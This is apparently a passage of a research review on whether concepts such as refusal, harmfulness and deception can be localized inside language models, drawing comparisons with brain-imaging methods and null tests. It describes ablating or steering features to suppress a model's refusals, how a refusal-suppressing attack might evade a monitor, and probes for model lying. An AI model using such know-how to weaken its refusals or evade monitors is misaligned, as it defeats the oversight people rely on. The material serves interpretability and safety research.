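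A classifier trained on 109 of the students and tested on the remaining one identified the category about 44% of the time, against 20% by chance. It did best on sexual desire (60%) and worst on amusement (34%). The team concluded that the ratings of pleasantness and arousal couldn't account for the classifier's success.

So the face carries some information about particular emotions. But fear can differ from disgust on average, in more than pleasantness and arousal, and still vary widely from one frightening thing to the next. The team had picked the clips that viewers agreed on most and that overlapped least with other emotions, a practice that *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* criticizes. Clips like these leave out most of the variety that constructionists describe.

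### Harm without refusal, refusal without harm

The same question applies to "refusal" and "harmfulness", because researchers often find both by subtracting a model's activity on harmless requests from its activity on harmful ones. A safety-trained model refuses the harmful requests and answers the others, so the difference could reflect the harm, the refusal or both.

Detecting harm and refusing can each occur without the other. Lee and colleagues found that a probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts in models that had never learned to refuse. Conversely, chat models refuse to reveal their system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions, although revealing it would hurt nobody.

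In 2025, Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal inside models. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) summarizes their finding that models encode harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction, and refusal at the tokens that follow it, just before the answer. Steering along the two directions also changed the models' behavior in different ways, which is stronger evidence that the two are distinct than the difference in position. A model has to process a request before it can decline it, so the two positions could reflect two stages of one process.

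The distinction between harm and refusal is useful for monitoring. If an attack suppresses refusal but leaves the signal for harm intact, a monitor that reads the harm signal could still raise an alarm when one that reads refusal would not.

### Two ways to turn down a request

Refusal may also be more than one thing. Khindkar and Povarova studied two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model with 42 layers. They used ten harmful requests, such as how to make sarin, ten questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is, and ten ordinary questions. At layer 20, they trained one classifier to separate the harmful requests from the ordinary questions, and another to separate the questions about the model from the same ordinary questions. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees.

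The geometry is weak evidence by itself. As the authors acknowledge, a classifier can separate almost any two groups when it has 3,584 numbers for each prompt and only 20 prompts. They also compared both directions with the standard refusal direction, which is computed by subtracting averages. The cosine similarity was 0.68 for the harmful-request direction and 0.24 for the other, which they take to mean that the standard direction mixes several components. But the 0.68 comes from comparing two calculations on the same prompts, so the difference between those two directions may reflect the method rather than anything in the model.

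Their interventions are more convincing. They broke the activity at layer 20 into about 16,000 features and removed the 250 most closely tied to each kind of request.

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 250 for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| 250 for questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features made no difference. The drop to 35% was based on the wording of the answers, and when another AI model judged them, it classed most of the lost refusals as evasions. The share of answers that neither refused nor evaded rose only from 0% to 10%. The features for questions about the model therefore seem to affect how Gemma declines more than whether it does.

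The researchers then added the harmful-minus-ordinary direction while Gemma answered questions about itself. Gemma still declined most of them, but it warned about harm and illegal activities, whereas before it had tended to describe itself as a language model. Such warning words and phrases rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same strength, the rate was between 1.13 and 2.16. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. When the researchers strengthened the harmful-request features during ordinary questions, Gemma refused 8 of 50 and described learning Spanish as potentially dangerous.

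Most of these results come from only ten to twenty prompts, and the word list included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide". The authors think Gemma has two separate mechanisms, because the two sets of features mattered at different depths. Their results also fit two detectors that feed a shared final stage. At layer 31, removing the harmful-request features also made Gemma somewhat more likely to answer questions about itself, as we would expect if the two paths had joined by then.

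Joad and colleagues (2026), whose research Khindkar and Povarova build on, also found that eleven categories of refusal in Gemma and Llama models had distinct directions but shared a core of features. Steering along any of these directions worked about equally well. Refusal in these models looks like one act with several triggers and styles. A developer who tests a safeguard only on requests for weapons therefore learns little about whether the model will keep its instructions secret. Khindkar and Povarova recommend reporting such test results separately for each category.

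### What counts as deception?

"Deception" is the hardest of these words because the cases people want to distinguish have so much in common. Each of the last three rows below differs from a lie in only one respect.

| | The statement is false | The model had the correct information | The user is misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Playing a liar in a story | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misleading omission | No | Yes | Yes |
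| Honest error | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on lies and truthful answers. The probe might learn to detect a conflict between the statement and the information the model has. It would then also fire on fiction about liars, and it would miss omissions. Or it might learn to detect that the user is being misled, and so fire on omissions but not on fiction. High accuracy on new lies can't show which one it learned, because a lie involves both. Neither version should fire on an honest error, since the model has no information that the statement is false. If a probe does fire on honest errors, it has probably learned something else, such as uncertainty or the topic.

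The probe results described earlier suggest that the distinctions matter. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe did much worse on deception when the model had not been prompted to deceive.

Still, a probe that fails on a new kind of deception doesn't prove that the model treats the two kinds differently, because the texts may also differ in length, format or subject. A cleaner experiment would use four versions of the same scene. For instance, a car seller could say the brakes are good or not mention them, and could either know or not know that they are bad. Researchers would train one probe on the two versions where the seller makes the claim and another on the two where the seller doesn't mention the brakes, then test each probe on the other pair. If both probes still detected deception, that would be good evidence that lies and omissions share something.

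### Are a network's categories cleaner than a person's?

There is a good argument that networks should be easier to sort into human categories than brains are. A brain has to keep a body alive as well as learn the word "fear". A language model learns from text in which people have already sorted experiences into these categories. Learning whatever the episodes called "fear" have in common in that text helps the model predict the next word.

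*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) tested part of this by comparing people's answers with models' answers. The study compares behavior because, its authors argue, human brains provide no emotion representation to compare with a model's activity. They wrote 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions, and each prompt named the emotion. Seventy-two Americans and eight models rated the scenarios on 17 scales, such as how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it required. The ratings place each scenario at a point in a 17-dimensional space, where the scenarios for each emotion form a cloud.

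The models' clouds were tighter and further apart than the human ones. A classifier using the ratings to distinguish two emotions was right 76% of the time for people and 94% to 97% for the models. The models also agreed with one another more than random groups of people did. Two of the newest, GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, had the tightest and best-separated clouds. The difference between models and people remained when the researchers removed the emotion's name from the models' prompts.

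The models were also more consistent than people about what separates two emotions. When asked which scales matter most, they gave rankings that partly matched their own ratings, with an average correlation of up to 0.55, compared with 0.06 for people. Unlike people, the models use emotion words somewhat like terms with definitions.

These results support the claim that models have cleaner categories, but they also show that those categories differ somewhat from human ones. Human guilt includes episodes that feel very different from one another, and much of that variety is missing from the models' version. The label "guilt" fits what the models do, and a researcher could use it to predict their answers, but in the models it refers to something narrower than what people mean by guilt.

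The comparison is limited because the human clouds combine ratings from many people. Each volunteer rated only 30 scenarios, or about two per emotion, so the data can't show whether one person's idea of guilt is as tidy as one model's. The paper reports that its results hold up after controlling for noise in the human ratings. But real differences between people would widen the human clouds even if each person were perfectly consistent.

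Training on human text may not be the whole explanation either. The paper also tracks a small open model, OLMo 3, through its training. After the model had learned from internet text, its cloud for each emotion was already tighter than the human one, but its clouds for different emotions were closer together than people's. They moved apart mainly in a later stage, when the model trained on material rich in reasoning. Later training as an assistant changed little. These results come from one family of models, and a model at the earliest stage may simply be bad at using rating scales.

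A probe could also learn too narrow a category. Anthropic's emotion vectors come from stories that Claude wrote. If models write about guilt in a few typical ways, a probe built from those stories may miss guilt that a person expresses in an unusual way. The same risk applies to deception probes trained on lies written by models.

The argument from text works best for concepts that a model needs to understand what people write, such as fear and harmfulness. For harmfulness, the probe results in models without safety training support the argument. The argument works less well for what a model does itself. Developers train a model to refuse, and the resulting behavior need not match any category that people already had. Deception is both a topic in text and something a model can do. A model can represent lying clearly as a topic and not use that representation when it lies, as the inactive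 "deception" features in *The Secret Agenda* suggest.

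## Would the finding survive a null test and pooling across models?

Even a well-defined concept can appear to be located somewhere it isn't. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. A cluster of voxels inside the salmon's brain cavity was significantly more active during the photographs than at rest.

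### How chance fills a brain map

The threshold was p < 0.001, so a voxel with no real response had a one in a thousand chance of passing. The team tested 8,064 voxels and should have expected about eight false positives, but they got 16. Neighboring voxels share noise, and the software blurs them together, so false positives tend to come in clusters that look like real activity.

A typical fMRI volume has about 130,000 voxels, including those outside the brain. At the usual 5% threshold, 6,500 of them (130,000 × 0.05) would pass by chance, and at a threshold of 0.001, 130 would.

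There are two common ways to correct for this. The first limits the chance of even one false positive anywhere on the map. Its simplest version divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 130,000, or about 0.0000004. That is stricter than necessary when neighboring voxels are similar, and it discards real responses. The second limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported voxels that are false positives. With either correction, the salmon had no active voxels, even when the researchers relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

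All the major software packages offered these corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that about 71% of 490 fMRI papers in five journals had corrected. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a later count in which 41% of 241 studies reported no formal correction. *Go Figure* argues that the salmon study's message was only that researchers should correct for the number of tests, although people often cite it as proof that fMRI is unreliable.

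The same arithmetic applies to neural networks. A researcher who tests all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-2 at the 5% level should expect about 51 of them to pass by chance.

### Small samples and seventy teams

Many fMRI studies have also been small. *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results* reanalyzed three published studies with 16, 29 and 30 participants. If a region's true response to fear were 0.3 standard deviations above neutral, a study of 16 people would detect it at the 5% level only about one time in five. The measured difference would have to reach 0.53 standard deviations to count as significant, so every study of that size that detected the response would overstate it by at least three quarters.

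A model in interpretability research corresponds to a volunteer in a brain study. Testing thousands of prompts on one model reveals a lot about that model but little about others. Even if a localization claim holds in all four unrelated models tested, it could still be false in half of all such models, because four successes in a row would then happen about 6% of the time.

Results also depend on who analyzes the data. In a study published in 2020 by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 70 teams received the same scans of 108 people making risky decisions and answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a certain brain region was active (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*). No two teams chose the same approach (Williams, *Research Teams Reach Different Results From Same Brain-Scan Data*). According to *The Failure of Blobology*, 84%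 of teams answered yes to one question, but only between about 20% and 40% did so for five others. At least about a fifth of the teams therefore got each of those five wrong, whichever answer was correct.

*fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a similar exercise with optical brain recordings. The results again depended partly on how the researchers analyzed the data, and also on their experience and the quality of the recordings.

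### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect cases in which interpretability methods gave plausible results for networks with random weights. In their own example, they ran 300 sentences from movie reviews through an untrained copy of BERT, a language model, and averaged the activity over each sentence. A simple probe could use these averages to predict better than chance whether a review was positive.

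A probe can detect sentiment in a random network because the network still gives each word its own consistent pattern of activity. The probe can learn that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews. The comparison with the salmon is therefore imperfect. The salmon's active voxels were noise, and correcting for the number of tests removed them. That correction won't remove the probe's result, because the random network's activity contains real information about the sentence. But the result doesn't show that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

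Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into thousands of rarely active features, have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which marked words had activated it. In many settings, the scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. The scores fell to about chance when the researchers instead replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

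Features in trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represented more abstract concepts, but features in random models did not. A high score therefore shows that someone can describe what activates a feature, not that the model learned anything from training.

Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Denis Sutter and others that existing causal methods for matching an algorithm to a network's activity can also, in general, find a match in a random network.

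### Testing against random networks

Méloux and colleagues propose a test that works with almost any interpretability method:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences, and measure it on the trained network.
2. Make several copies of the network with the same architecture but random weights.
3. Apply the whole method to each copy from the beginning, including training a new probe, and record the score.
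4. Count how many copies score at least as high as the trained network, and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (number of copies + 1)

They tried this on three kinds of probe, with 20 random copies each time.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a movie review is positive | BERT | Better in every layer | Not reliably better in any layer |
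| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Better | Reliably better only in the middle layers |
| A place's latitude and longitude | Pythia-160m | Better, even before the first layer | Reliably better in the final layers |

The test rejected some findings but not others. BERT may still represent sentiment despite the result in the first row, because the trained model's advantage over the random copies grew in later layers and 20 copies make for a weak test. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 5% level only if it beats all of them. Correcting for 12 layers by dividing the 5% threshold by 12 would require at least 239 copies.

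For attention heads, a test that needs less compute is to record only the highest-scoring head in each random copy. If a head in the trained model outscores the best head in each of 19 copies, it passes at the 5% level, however many heads there are.

Random weights are too easy a comparison for refusal, though. A random network writes gibberish, so almost any finding about how a chat model refuses would pass the test. Méloux and colleagues call this kind of test "a very low bar". A better comparison removes only what the claim is about. In the geography experiment, for example, they kept the learned vectors for each token and randomized the layers above them. If the claim is that safety training taught a model to detect harm, the natural comparison is the same model before safety training. Lee and colleagues made that comparison, and their probe worked almost as well on the model before safety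 training.

### Eighty-five circuits for one behavior

A finding can pass these tests even when many other findings would pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. For each circuit, they removed everything else and tested whether the circuit still gave the right answers.

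Eighty-five different circuits did so perfectly, and each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. The researchers then started from two algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

Some of the 85 circuits may differ by only a connection or two, so the count may exaggerate their differences. The problem also shrank when the team trained a network on up to four tasks at once, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. But as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Nobody can do such a count for a language model, and the researchers accept that large models may behave differently.

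Statisticians would call the question "which circuit does this?" unidentifiable here, meaning that no amount of this kind of data would single out one answer. If we know only that two numbers add up to ten, we can't work out what they are by measuring the sum more precisely, but we can if we learn that they differ by four. Likewise, researchers can't find out which of 85 perfectly behaving circuits the network uses by running more prompts through them. They need another kind of evidence, such as what happens when they remove a circuit and leave everything else in place.

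By this standard, we can identify the effect of ablating a component, but we can't identify that component as the mechanism's location if other pathways could produce the same behavior.

A developer may not need a unique explanation to steer a model. If a circuit lets the developer predict and control refusals, it may not matter that 84 others would work as well. But an inspector who watches one circuit needs to know that the model isn't using another.

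### What stays in place when researchers repeat the search

Researchers can repeat a search on the same model to test whether the method gives consistent results, or on a copy trained from a different random starting point to test whether the concept is found in the same location there.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studied two models of protein sequences and ran five searches for the parts that detect repeated stretches. In the model ESM-3, about 83% of the attention heads that appeared in any search appeared in at least four of the five (149 of 180). Only 36% of the neurons were that stable (3,394 of 9,461).

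If a search selects different components when it is repeated, the function may not be localized. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) looked for heads that make image models respond to writing in a picture. In a CLIP model, retraining the tool that ranks the heads left the selected set unchanged. In a model called InternVL, the overlap between two runs fell to 0.25 in the deepest selected layer. Intervening on the heads also had no effect in InternVL, perhaps because there was no localized circuit to find.

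A result can also be stable across random seeds but depend on the prompt. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found the same heads with all five seeds in three of its four arrangements of the evidence. But it selected a single head in the "front" arrangement and twelve other heads in the "back" arrangement. A researcher who tested only one of these two would have found the same heads with every seed, and the result wouldn't have held for the other.

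Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction of the model's activity. The unstable ones were rarer and more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation.

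However, the unstable features together covered much the same subspace in every run. Different sets of features can cover the same subspace, so if a "deception" feature fails to reappear in another run, the information it carried may still be there, divided differently among the features.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, studied 26 small GPT-style designs and trained most of them 50 times. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another trained copy of the same design. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity between matched heads was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads would have some similarity, and 0.70 is less agreement than it sounds.

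In the deeper models, the middle layers were the least stable, and longer prompts made them even less stable. This complicates safety research, because Huang and colleagues found many of Llama-2's most important refusal heads in the middle and later layers. Weight decay, a common training setting, made the heads in deeper models much more stable with almost no loss in performance.

The residual stream varied less between copies than the heads that write to it. The team used a more forgiving measure for the stream that ignores rotations, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But it fits a pattern in which individual heads and features vary more than subspaces and algorithms do. The autoencoder results fit this pattern too, as do two 2024 studies that Hu and colleagues cite, in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training, tasks and model sizes while the components that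 carried it out changed.

### What a pooled test of refusal would need

Most of the safety studies described above used between one and ten models and one main method. Early brain-imaging studies of fear were similarly limited until researchers pooled them with studies of other emotions. A pooled test of refusal could follow the same plan, with some improvements that networks make possible.

Pooling the finding across models would first require shared coordinates. Brain researchers map their results onto a standard brain, but layer 12 of an 18-layer model doesn't correspond to layer 12 of a 32-layer one. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, is a reasonable substitute. Bali and colleagues found that heads from models of different sizes grouped together by relative depth. In relative depth, the published "safety layers" run from 0.19 to 0.38 in Llama-3, 0.19 to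 0.44 in Llama-2, 0.33 to 0.61 in Gemma and 0.34 to 0.47 in Phi-3.

All four blocks include a depth of about 0.35, but this overlap is suggestive at best. The blocks are so long that four blocks of the same lengths, placed at random, would all share some depth about one time in ten. The four results also come from a single study.

Comparing directions across models requires a different kind of coordinate, because the numbers in one model's residual stream don't correspond to those in another's. Researchers could compare how strongly the same prompts activate each model's refusal direction. They would have to decide in advance what counts as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a loose rule, which requires only that two features write in similar directions, and a strict one, which also requires that the weights that detect them be similar.

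Every model should get the same prompts, and these should come from several sources because Li and colleagues found that adding one new source could change which neurons seemed important. The prompts should cover different kinds of refusal and other concepts, such as uncertainty, disagreement with the user and sarcasm. Without the other concepts, the test could show that a location is consistently linked to refusal but not that it is specific to refusal.

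The negative controls would include shuffled labels, randomly chosen heads from the same layers, and each model before its safety training. Researchers should publish the score of every layer and head, including those that had no effect. Brain researchers who had only lists of peaks couldn't recover the weaker results. Because the 70 teams submitted full statistical maps, others could later pool 55 of them. Méloux and colleagues also recommend registering the analysis in advance and sharing the recorded activity.

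A sample of independent models is hard to assemble. Llama-2 and Vicuna share a base model, so they should count as one, just as the better brain meta-analyses count studies rather than activation peaks. Retraining a large model many times costs too much. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used nine public retrainings of Pythia-14M, but a model with 14 million parameters is too small to study refusal. Repeating only the safety training several times from the same base model would be cheaper, and would show whether refusal ends up in the same place each time.

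Testing, say, 20 unrelated models with three methods would make the possible outcomes easy to tell apart. If refusal fell in the same narrow band of depth in nearly all the models with all three methods, and the other concepts didn't, refusal would have a better-established location than fear has in the brain. If the band changed with the method, the location would be an artifact of the method. If the heads varied while the directions kept responding to the same prompts, researchers would have good reason to monitor the direction and stop looking for the heads.
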